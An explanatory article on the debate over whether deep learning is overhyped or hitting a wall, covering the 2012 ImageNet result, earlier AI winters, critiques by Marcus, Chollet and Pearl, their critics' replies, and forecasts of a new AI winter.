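# Is deep learning overhyped or hitting a wall? The dispute among experts since 2012

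## Deep learning, the 2012 breakthrough and the earlier AI winters

Deep learning is a method of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers in a large network of simple units, instead of following rules a programmer wrote for the task. Current systems for recognizing speech, translating between languages and generating text, including the chatbot ChatGPT, rely on it. It became prominent in 2012, when such a network won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and experts have argued ever since about how far it can go. Some hold that its promoters oversell it, or that it lacks something intelligence needs. Others expect progress to stall or investors to lose patience. Defenders of deep learning reply that critics keep announcing limits that the next systems exceed. Part of the argument concerns history, because AI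 had gone through high hopes and disappointment well before 2012.

### Neural networks and training

A neural network consists of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The units are arranged in layers. In a network that classifies photographs, the first layer takes in the colour values of the pixels, each later layer takes in the output of the layer before it, and the last layer gives a score for each possible label.

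The weights start as random numbers, so the first scores are worthless. To improve them, the training program feeds in a photograph whose label it already has, compares the scores with that label, and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the loss L. Backpropagation then works from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so the new w equals the old w minus η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. It repeats this over many examples. Nobody decides in advance what a given unit should respond to. Developers then test the finished network on examples not used in training.

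"Deep" refers to the number of layers in a network. Extra layers let a network compute functions that a single unit cannot. Suppose a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, should switch on when exactly one of them is 1, a function called XOR. The unit switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than some threshold t. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights and threshold works. Adding a layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a third switches on when the first is on and the second is off. Later layers can use features that earlier layers have computed. In image networks, the early layers typically respond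 to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to textures, parts and whole objects. Adding layers also adds weights, which requires more examples and more computation.

### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a large collection of hand-labelled photographs. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled ones. Because a photograph often shows several things at once, the main measure was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct label was not among the program's five guesses.

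Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 contest with a network later called AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their original paper, also reports a top-5 error of 17.0 per cent on the images of the 2010 contest, and an error of 37.5 per cent when only the first guess counted. The network had 60 million weights and 650,000 units, arranged in five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones. In a convolutional layer, the same small set of weights slides across the whole picture, so a detector for a vertical edge works anywhere in it.

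Little of this was new in principle. Researchers had trained networks by backpropagation since the 1980s, and convolutional networks date from the same decade. The Toronto group had an unusually large labelled data set and the hardware to use it. A network with 60 million adjustable weights can simply memorize a small collection of pictures and then fail on new ones. Even with 1.2 million photographs, the group had to guard against this, for instance by shifting and mirroring the images to produce extra examples. Graphics chips, designed for video games, carry out many multiplications at once, and training a network consists mostly of multiplications. The group trained its network in five to six days on two graphics cards. Competitors in 2012 mostly wrote by hand the procedures that picked out edges and textures, and used a learning program only for the final sorting. Within about two years,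 nearly all entrants had switched to deep networks. The contest tested only the sorting of pictures into known categories, so its results could not settle anything about language or reasoning. It was influential because the recipe of more data, more computation and a larger network looked repeatable.

### Early promises and the first winter

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after disappointed expectations. Histories usually date the first from about 1974 to 1980. The expectations before it had been extravagant. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organizations, as the historian Thomas Haigh recalls in his Communications of the ACM column *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*. Simon and most other leaders of the field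 worked on symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols according to rules, as in logic or algebra. The rival approach was the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed with money from the US Navy.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what these simple neural networks could not compute, most famously XOR. Many readers concluded that neural networks were finished, and funding for them was scarce in the 1970s. The proofs did not support so broad a conclusion, and Papert (1988) conceded that the book had exposed serious limitations only in one-layer perceptrons and had been misleading in what it suggested about other networks. Researchers in 1969 already knew that networks with more layers could compute XOR, but they lacked a practical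 way to train them, and backpropagation came into wide use only in the 1980s.

Symbolic AI also came under criticism in Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's assessment, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill (1973) found respectable work in practical automation and in computer models of the brain, but saw little reason to fund the attempt to join them in a general science of intelligent machines. He wrote that discoveries in no part of the field had had "the major impact that was then promised". He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine the items in a store of knowledge grows so fast with the size of the store that a program searching through them soon exhausts any computer. Programs succeeded, he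 observed, only when programmers had built in a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject. He judged handwriting recognition to be completely out of reach and saw little future for general machine translation. Neural networks now do both, so he was right about the limits of the methods he examined but wrong about whether these goals could be reached.

According to an overview that now accompanies the Lighthill report, British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM, however, that the council commissioned Lighthill to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. He adds that the US Congress restricted military funding of research for reasons that had more to do with Vietnam than with AI. Meanwhile, the main American society for AI specialists grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by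 mid-1978. Membership reflects interest rather than grant money, and Haigh allows that the few elite laboratories may well have suffered, but his figures still make it hard to describe the period as a winter for the whole field.

### Expert systems and the second winter

The next boom turned Lighthill's observation about narrow knowledge into a product, the expert system. This is a program that applies if-then rules to a specialist's problem, such as diagnosing a blood infection. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed human experts, wrote down their rules, and corrected those that led to errors in test cases. The commercial showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) into working configurations. It began with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's *How the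 AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. By 1985 companies were investing about a billion dollars a year. Governments also invested, partly out of fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state programme to build intelligent computers. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, with self-driving military vehicles as one of its aims. Neural networks had no part in this boom, and Elaine Rich's popular 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences.

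In 1984, during a boom in AI, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel at its annual meeting on whether the boom would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript. The chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case in which the American and Japanese programmes failed, every start-up went under, large companies lost interest and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects to hide the connection with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

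Roger Schank, also of Yale, explained how it might come about. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had barely studied the subject. When the groups produced less than expected, the companies' presidents would complain to officials near the Secretary of Defense that they had spent millions for nothing, and the government would cut its research funding. Popular retellings usually include the press in this sequence, but Schank said the press was irrelevant. The panel did not agree that any of it would happen. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, the designer of XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support. He thought they would become better informed if a fair share of the systems proved useful.

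By the end of the decade much of the worst case had come true. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares that boom with the present one, lists the technical reasons. Expert systems were brittle, giving unreliable answers at or beyond the edge of their rules. They could not learn as the world they described changed, and they handled uncertain information badly. They were also expensive to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and according to Communications of the ACM, few other companies could afford anything similar while a shortage of specialists was driving up wages. DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, when the programme was also facing budget cuts.

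The market for Lisp machines collapsed for a different reason. Firms such as Symbolics built these costly workstations specially to run Lisp, the programming language of most AI research. In 1987 buyers turned away from them because general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could run the same programs for much less money. An industry worth about half a billion dollars disappeared, though the programs still worked. According to Senator, rule-based processing survived as an ordinary feature of database systems.

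### The boom since 2012

Deep learning spread quickly beyond photographs. By the end of 2012, research groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had jointly reported large gains from deep networks in speech recognition. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the Google-owned company DeepMind that combined deep networks with a search through possible moves, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that processes each word by drawing directly on the other words in the passage. It became the basis of large language models, neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-3, presented in 2020, had 175 billion weights, nearly three thousand times as many as the ImageNet winner. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Research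 on large language models grew abruptly. Senator counted one paper with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title at the AAAI conference of 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

### What "overhyped" and "hit a wall" can mean

People who say deep learning is overhyped or has hit a wall may be making any of four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The mildest criticism is that promoters exaggerate. One can check this by comparing a promise, such as Simon's 1960 forecast, with what the systems could do by the promised date. Even if the promise was exaggerated, the method might still fulfil it later.

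A claim that the method has a ceiling goes further, since the claim is that no amount of data or computation will produce a certain ability. Such a claim means little until the speaker names both the method and the ability. The XOR proof is a rare clear example. It shows that a one-layer network cannot compute XOR however long it is trained, but it does not apply to networks with more layers.

Progress has slowed when systems improve less per year, or per dollar, than they used to. This can happen without any ceiling, for example because suitable text or money for chips runs short. A method may also advance at full speed until shortly before it reaches its ceiling. In everyday use, "wall" covers both a ceiling and a slowdown. A careful statement uses it for the point beyond which a given method stops yielding worthwhile gains, and specifies the method and the gains.

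The final prediction is that funding will dry up, which depends on the patience of investors and governments as much as on the technology. Buyers abandoned Lisp machines even though the machines worked, and funders can keep paying for years for systems that do not work.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another, as Drew McDermott did in 1984. He convened his panel because he feared that expectations of AI were too high, but after describing his worst case, he told the audience that he thought neither it nor a milder version was very likely. He turned out to be right to worry about expectations, but his forecast about funding was wrong.

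## The argument that deep learning lacks abilities intelligence needs

Critics who think deep learning is fundamentally limited disagree about which ability it cannot achieve. Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist at New York University, says it is the ability to apply a rule to cases unlike those in the training data. François Chollet, who wrote the deep learning library Keras and worked at Google, says it is the ability to learn new skills from little experience. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, says it is the ability to know what an action would cause.

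### Marcus's ten limits

Marcus had expressed doubts in The New Yorker in 2012, the year of the ImageNet result, and published the full case in January 2018. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, wrote that the method "may well be approaching a wall" and listed ten weaknesses:

- Deep learning systems need very large numbers of examples.
- What they learn transfers poorly to slightly altered tasks.
- They have no natural way to represent hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a sentence.
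- They struggle to draw conclusions that a text leaves unstated.
- Nobody can read off what their millions of weights mean.
- Developers rarely build in existing knowledge, such as the laws of physics.
- The systems do not distinguish causes from correlations.
- They presume a stable world, and Marcus expected them to do badly in changeable fields such as politics and economics.
- They are easy to fool. Researchers made a plastic turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle.
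- Engineers cannot guarantee how they will behave on new data, which makes it hard to build them into larger systems.

Marcus attached the words "thus far" to most of these, so they describe the systems of 2018 and don't rule out improvement. He also did not want to abandon deep learning, which he thought was an excellent tool for sorting sights and sounds into categories. But he thought researchers would have to supplement it with other methods to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems.

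To illustrate how much data deep learning needs, Gary Marcus invented the word "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 and under 21. Anyone who reads that definition can tell at once whether a friend has a schmister. Deep learning in 2018 had no mechanism for learning a concept from a definition, and it worked best with thousands or even billions of examples. Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had won the ImageNet contest, had a related worry about convolutional networks, which cope with an object that shifts position but have no comparable way to handle a new viewing angle. Hinton and his co-authors warned in 2017 that covering such variations would take exponentially more detectors or labelled pictures.

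The complaint that deep learning needs too much data is partly out of date. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could use a made-up word in a sentence after receiving a definition, with no change to its weights. But OpenAI had first trained it on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Language models now need large amounts of data mainly for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of their training.

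Marcus's main example of weak transfer was a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen's pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A widely shared video claimed that the program had realized it should dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus objected that it had no concept of a wall or a tunnel and had only learned what to do in particular situations. A later DeepMind method failed when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle to a different height or placed a barrier in the middle of the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang found similar fragility in sixteen programs that answered questions about short passages. Adding a distracting sentence to each passage reduced their mean accuracy from 75 to 36 per cent.

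The complaint about hierarchy came from linguistics. In "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record", the words "crossed the Atlantic" belong to a clause that identifies the teenager. Language networks of the time took in a sentence as a string of words, and nothing in their design marked one phrase as part of another. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had made a similar argument in 1988. They held that thinking consists of operations on structured expressions, and that this is why a person who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In 2017, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested newer networks by training them to turn commands into sequences of actions. The networks did well on commands that resembled the training examples. But if they had learned "jump" only on its own, they could not carry out "jump twice",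 even though they had learned "walk twice".

Some of Marcus's followers put the case more strongly than he did. Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, called neural networks' failure at extrapolation "absolute" and wrote that they give every word of an input equal weight. The second claim was already wrong, because transformers, introduced in 2017, let some words count for more than others.

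### The network that could copy only even numbers

Marcus traced many of the ten limits to a single problem, generalization beyond the training data, and he had shown it in an experiment. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he trained small networks to copy numbers. He wrote each number in binary, as a row of ten digits, each 0 or 1. Each network had an input unit and an output unit for each digit, with ten more units in a layer between them. In binary, even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers end in 1.

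A network trained on all 1,024 possible numbers copied them correctly. Marcus then trained a network on even numbers only. It could copy even numbers, including some he had held back from training, but it turned each odd number into the even number just below it. Given 15 (1111 in binary), for instance, it produced 14 (1110).

The cause is the way backpropagation changes the weights. The output units in these networks convert their sums into a value o between 0 and 1. Let t be the correct value for an output unit and h the activity of a unit in the middle layer. In each training step, the weight w on the connection between them changes by

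η · (t − o) · o(1 − o) · h.

Even numbers all end in 0, so the correct answer t for the last output unit is 0 in every example. The factor (0 − o) is always negative and the others are positive, so every step lowers w, and the unit ends up staying off whatever the input. The other nine output units learn to pass on both 0s and 1s, but their correct answers do not appear in the formula for the last unit. They can influence it only indirectly, through the middle layer, and this was not enough to teach it to pass on 1s.

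The weights leading out of the last input unit also keep their random starting values, because the change in each weight is proportional to the unit's activity, which is always 0 during training. An odd number switches the unit on for the first time, sending a signal through these untrained weights towards an output unit that has been trained to stay off.

Marcus varied the number of units, the number of layers, the size of the training steps and the order of the examples, and the network still failed. He also trained a network to copy all the numbers, including odd ones, then taught it to reverse the order of the digits using only even numbers. It still could not reverse odd numbers.

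Marcus added that the network makes no mathematical error, since the training examples fit the rule "copy even numbers and subtract 1 from odd ones" as well as they fit "copy the number". The adults he asked informally always chose plain copying. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003) also described experiments with seven-month-old infants. The infants listened for two minutes to made-up sentences with the same first and last syllable, such as "ga na ga", and then heard sentences made of new syllables. They paid attention for longer to sentences that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe". Marcus concluded that infants learn abstract rules, though other researchers questioned whether the infants needed more than statistical learning.

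The XOR proof showed that no weights would let a one-layer network compute XOR. Here suitable weights do exist, since training on every number produced them. Marcus claims that backpropagation will not find them if the network trains on even numbers alone.

### Networks that escape the problem

A network can pass the test if a single input unit represents the whole number by its level of activity, such as an activity of 15 for the number 15, and one connection joins it to a single output unit. Training on a few even numbers sets the weight on that connection to 1, and the network then copies odd numbers too. But it can only calculate simple formulas such as 2x or x + 3, so it could never learn a phone book, where no formula leads from the name to the number.

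Another solution is to use the same small network for each digit in turn. The other digits are sometimes 1, so the shared weights learn to copy a 1, and they do so in the last position too. Convolutional layers similarly share weights across a picture. Marcus acknowledged in 2018 that convolution solves the problem for objects that shift position, but he did not consider it a general solution. Some researchers have also built networks that link roles to the things that fill them. For example, a unit for "the one who loves" and a unit for "Peter" might become active in the same rhythm, which marks Peter as the lover.

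Marcus thinks these designs work because they use network parts to manipulate symbols. A network that goes through the digits one by one amounts to a short computer program with the instruction "copy each digit". In 1998 he was arguing against a theory in psychology that the mind can do without such operations, and networks with a built-in copying step do not refute that argument. But counting these networks as symbol manipulation makes his later claims about AI harder to test, because a defender of deep learning can regard shared weights as ordinary network design.

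Transformers use the same weights at every position in a text and can copy a word from an earlier position into their output. In 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic identified parts of trained transformers that do this copying. The 1998 obstacle therefore does not directly apply to modern language models, at least for words that appear in their training data. But a model that applies the copying rule everywhere may still apply other rules unevenly.

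### Symbol manipulation and the case for hybrids

In March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, Marcus made his case to general readers in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus. He explained that a symbol is a pattern that stands for something, as the binary number 01000001 stands for the letter A in computers. Manipulating symbols takes variables, operations and bindings. In x = y + 2, the letters are variables and the plus sign is an operation, and binding y to 12 makes x equal 14. The operation works on any number, even one nobody has used before, just as a word processor's copy command works on any text. The network in the even-number experiment had no variable that could stand for any input number, so it had to learn about each digit separately.

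Marcus admitted that programs made only of symbols had done poorly at recognizing images and speech. He argued for hybrids that use neural networks to learn from large amounts of data and symbolic programs to reason. In psychology, he had worked on a small hybrid model of the English past tense. A network-like memory stores irregular pairs such as "sing" and "sang", while a rule adds "-ed" to any other verb, including invented ones like "outgorbachev".

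Marcus gave several reasons for this approach in the Nautilus essay. People have already written down much of the world's knowledge in symbols, from recipes to history, and making a network relearn it all from scratch seemed wasteful. Neural networks still made mistakes in arithmetic, and symbolic programs are easier to check by formal proof. Marcus also cited a 2021 competition in which programs played NetHack, a computer game that creates a new dungeon each time. The best symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by about three to one. He thought this was because a player cannot memorize the dungeons, but a single contest is weak evidence of what deep learning could do with more training.

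Marcus claimed in the essay that deep learning alone would never produce trustworthy general intelligence. Separately, he suggested that progress might already be reaching diminishing returns, and he doubted that scaling laws (fitted formulas linking a model's prediction error to its size, data and computation) would hold forever. The most vivid evidence, such as GPT-3's statement that a person who drank cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it was now dead, showed that the models of the time were unreliable. Such mistakes are consistent with both claims but do not establish either.

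### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet, who works on deep learning himself, reached a similar conclusion. In *Is Deep Learning, AI Overhyped?* (2016), he wrote that deep learning and AI were overhyped in many respects. He called the progress in recognizing images and speech amazing, but thought people outside the field were extrapolating too much from it.

The next year, in *The limitations of deep learning*, Chollet (2017) explained why. An input to a network can be thought of as a point in a space with a dimension for each pixel or word. Training smoothly bends and stretches this space until, for example, pictures of cats and pictures of dogs end up in different regions. This works as long as new inputs land close to training examples, and Chollet called the result "local generalization". People are also capable of what he called "extreme generalization", handling situations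 they have never met with little or no new data. To land a rocket on the moon, a deep network would need a huge number of practice launches, whereas engineers can work out a course from the laws of physics.

Chollet also doubted that smooth transformations could represent most of the programs one might want a machine to learn. In *The future of deep learning*, a post on the Keras Blog, he predicted that models would become more like computer programs, combining neural networks with modules for reasoning and search. Such models resemble Marcus's hybrids, although Chollet wanted machines to assemble them automatically.

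In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that AI researchers had been measuring the wrong thing. Benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks for comparing systems, measure skill. Developers can give a program almost any level of skill by supplying enough training data or writing enough knowledge into it. A chess program can beat every human player and still be useless at a new card game. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills at new tasks. Simplified, his formula is

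intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

Two learners with the same starting knowledge may reach the same score on an unfamiliar puzzle, one after ten examples and the other after ten million. The first is far more intelligent by this measure. Chollet put the idea into practice by publishing ARC, a set of puzzles that each give a few examples of a rule for changing a coloured grid.

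Under Chollet's definition, systems can keep improving on benchmarks without becoming more intelligent. But the definition is hard to apply exactly. The full version relies on quantities from information theory that no program can compute in general, and it is not obvious how to count prior knowledge. Humans get some of theirs from evolution, and one could argue that pre-training plays a similar part for a language model. A business may also not care how a program acquired its skills, as long as they are the ones the business needs.

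### Pearl's objection about causes

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus illustrated the problem of causation with children's height and vocabulary. Taller children know more words, but neither causes the other. Both increase with age. A network can use height to predict vocabulary without representing why the two are correlated.

Pearl turned the point into a mathematical argument. Suppose that X and Y can each be 0 or 1, and that in thousands of observations they always match, with both equal to 1 half the time. Perhaps chance determines X and X causes Y, or perhaps chance determines Y and Y causes X. Both cases produce the same observations, so more observations of the same kind will never reveal which case is real. Setting X to 1 would distinguish them. If X causes Y, Y will always be 1, but if Y causes X, Y will still be 1 only half the time. Pearl writes P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of Y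 when someone sets X, and P(Y | X) for its probability when someone merely observes X.

Experiments can settle that question, but not every counterfactual question, meaning a question about what would have happened otherwise. If half the treated patients in a drug trial recover, and so do half the untreated patients, the drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. The totals would be the same either way, so they can't show whether a treated patient who died would have lived without the drug.

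Pearl's remedy is to add assumptions about what causes what, usually as a diagram of arrows. If age affects both height and vocabulary, and no other common cause exists, then the effect of changing height is

P(vocabulary | do(height)) = Σ P(vocabulary | height, age) · P(age),

where the sum runs over all ages. Children of the same age have similar vocabularies whether they are tall or short, so the formula gives no effect. Every number in it comes from ordinary observations, but the decision to adjust for age comes from the diagram.

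In a paper he discussed at a leading machine learning conference in December 2017, Pearl argued that human-level AI could not emerge from "model-blind" learning machines, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). *The Book of Why* (2018), which he wrote with Dana Mackenzie, says that deep learning has produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *QOTD*, presented that line as capturing the central dispute in modern AI.

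The mathematics is sound, but it applies to any system that learns only from passive observation, not just to neural networks. A network that learns by acting, as game-playing programs do, can see what its actions do. Books and web pages also contain causal claims and reports of experiments, so a language model does not learn only from passive observation.

### The replies

Replies to Marcus's 2018 paper came within days. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, called it disappointing. In a post reproduced in TNW's *That’s not how any of this works*, he complained that Marcus barely addressed successes such as translation and treated the 1,000 categories of ImageNet as a small problem. In posts quoted by Synced, he said that deep translation systems build a representation of a sentence in memory and do better than anything symbolic AI had produced. He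 saw deep learning as a new style of programming whose reusable parts researchers were still discovering. He was right that deep learning translated better than symbolic systems, but Marcus had not claimed that symbols alone would do better.

Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, agreed with Dietterich. He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and said that Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. The charge of confusion was unfair, since Marcus had discussed learning without labels and written that it was compatible with deep learning. But Marcus had also seen no progress towards open-ended inference in that kind of learning, and LeCun's side has fared better on this point. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text and now routinely answer the kind of question that Marcus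 thought deep learning had little to offer on, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

Marcus later protested that people had misread him. In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, he called deep learning a "terrific tool" for some problems, but not a panacea. Some of its defenders also had doubts about the pace of research. According to Synced, Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had agreed at a Montreal conference in October 2017 that deep learning was no longer advancing quickly.

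Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, debated Marcus there in December 2019. He accepted much of Marcus's diagnosis, saying that current networks generalized poorly beyond their training data and needed something like the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call System 2. But he expected to achieve this by extending deep learning, with networks made of reusable modules and with attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weight the parts of its input by relevance. He did not want to add the rules and logic of symbolic AI.

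Much of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as deep learning. Around the time of the debate, LeCun defined it as building networks of adjustable modules and training them from examples with gradient-based methods. By that definition, a network with memory, shared weights and attention is still deep learning, even if it manipulates something like variables. Marcus was criticizing the networks in common use, so he could see these additions as a concession to his view.

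### How the critics' views have changed

In interviews since 2023, Pearl has accepted that language models can answer some causal questions, because their training text contains causal explanations that people wrote. He does not think they discover those explanations from raw data, and he still holds that making models larger will not remove the mathematical limits.

Chollet has changed his view more. He had long argued that making language models larger brought almost no progress on the kind of novel tasks in ARC. In December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a reasoning model (a language model trained by trial and reward to work through long intermediate steps before it answers). Chollet called its ARC results a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, though he did not consider it AGI. In 2025 he helped found Ndea, a laboratory that aims to combine deep learning with a search for programs,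 much as he had proposed in 2017.

Marcus has changed his position the least. In *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with Hoffmann shortly after the 2024 Nobel Prizes, he cited the even-number experiment again and said that current networks still had trouble with cases far from their training data. He recommended combining them with classical AI, but thought this would get only part of the way. In 2025 he added that newer models do better partly because they can run computer code, which in his view makes them hybrids. He had warned in 2018 that overselling deep learning could cause another AI winter, and he told Hoffmann that the market might crash if developers could not stop language models from making things up.

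## The prediction that a new AI winter is coming

In May 2018, four months after Marcus's warning, the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski went further and wrote in a blog post that a new AI winter was already approaching. The post got nearly a quarter of a million views in six months, and Bloomberg, Forbes and the BBC covered it. Similar warnings followed in 2019 and 2020, and since 2025 the worry has returned as fear of a financial bubble.

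Such forecasts are hard to check because "AI winter" can mean several things. In AIhub's *Can we avoid another AI winter* (2020), a discussion among researchers, Oskar von Stryk noted that the phrase might refer to a cooling of overheated expectations, falling funding or a lack of progress. Another participant answered that people usually mean funding. Piekniewski's evidence was mostly about expectations and progress, and he said little about how either would affect funding.

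### Piekniewski's forecast

In *AI winter is well on its way*, Piekniewski (2018) conceded that nothing had changed on the surface. The main machine learning conference was still oversubscribed and chief executives were still promising driverless cars, but he thought he could see cracks underneath.

Some of his evidence concerned the mood of leading researchers. He found that Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded Google's deep learning team, posted 0.80 tweets a day in 2016, 0.67 in 2017 and 0.26 in 2018 up to 24 May. Piekniewski also noted that Yann LeCun had stopped running Facebook's AI research to become the company's chief AI scientist, and that prominent researchers were meeting officials in Canada and France to secure grants. He inferred that the big companies were losing interest, though he admitted he was reading body language. The tweet count is especially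 weak evidence, because the 2018 figure amounts to about 38 tweets and Ng's rate had also dropped by almost half in 2015, the year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

Piekniewski's argument about computation was more substantial. OpenAI had published a chart of the computation used to train well-known systems since 2012. Piekniewski supposed that networks a thousand times larger than AlexNet now existed and asked whether they were a thousand times as capable, or even a hundred times. Image classifiers on the chart had stopped improving much after roughly a tenfold increase in computation. The systems that used the most were game players such as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which generates its own training examples by playing against itself. He concluded that extra computation helps little without far more data, and that only simulated games could supply that much.

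The evidence from images was weaker than it looked. By 2015 the best networks had cut the top-5 error on ImageNet to under 4 per cent, so even a far better classifier could improve little on that test. The prediction about data turned out to be wrong, because language models can learn from ordinary unlabelled text, and people had already written an enormous amount of it.

Piekniewski thought driverless cars had done the most damage to deep learning's reputation. In California, Nvidia's test car, which relied on a single network to turn camera images into driving commands, could not go ten miles without a person taking over. Tesla had missed its own deadline for driving a car across the United States without human help. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software had spent seconds trying to classify what was in front of it. Popular Science's *Another AI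 winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* cited a calculation by Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, that the cars would need human intervention at least 60 per cent less often each year to be safe enough by the early 2020s. Over five years, that would cut interventions to about a hundredth of their starting level. The magazine put the actual improvement at 20 per cent in some years and single digits in others. Even a steady 20 per cent would leave about a third of the interventions after five years.

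Piekniewski compared predicting an AI winter to predicting a stock market crash. He thought a winter would almost certainly come, but that no one could say when. He guessed "perhaps sooner rather than later" and did not claim to know how deep it would be. Because he gave no date or threshold, no number of good years could prove him wrong.

### His follow-up six months later

Piekniewski (October 2018) complained in *AI winter* that some readers thought he had said the hype was already declining. He called hype a "lagging indicator", meaning that excitement continues after its basis has weakened, so sold-out conferences did not contradict him. That defence is reasonable, but it weakens his evidence about mood, because if enthusiasm lags behind reality, a sudden drop in one man's tweets is not an early warning.

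Most of his new evidence again came from cars. Tesla had removed its "full self-driving" option from the order menu. Reuters' sources said that Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company, was missing internal targets. Waymo's cars reportedly had trouble turning left and merging onto freeways. Uber had cut back its programme and was rumoured to want to sell it, which it did in 2020. Outside driving, Rethink Robotics had closed, and professional players had beaten OpenAI's program at the video game Dota 2 after most of the rules favouring the program were removed. He also quoted François Chollet, who thought that about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014 but that progress was the slowest in five years.

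Some of these examples went out of date quickly. Piekniewski had written that AI had still not solved Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that gives players very few rewards to learn from. Three days later he added a note that OpenAI had succeeded by rewarding its program for reaching unpredictable situations. In April 2019 OpenAI's Dota program beat the reigning world champions. But success at games is little evidence of whether a car can handle an unfamiliar junction, and Piekniewski had always considered games beside the point. He wanted machines to master the perception and movement that come easily to animals.

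Piekniewski expected the bubble to take a while to deflate. In May 2019, he still said in *AI circus, mid 2019 update* (Piekniewski, 2019) that it was bursting, although he thought Hinton, LeCun and Bengio fully deserved their Turing Award.

### The warnings of 2019 and 2020

Jérôme Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, had a more specific worry about cost. OpenAI had estimated that the computation used for the most advanced systems had grown tenfold every year since 2012. At that rate, an experiment costing $1 million would cost $1 billion three years later unless computation got cheaper. According to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019), Pesenti said that companies such as Facebook and Google were already reaching the limit of what they could afford for one experiment. He expected more computation to keep producing gains, but more slowly.

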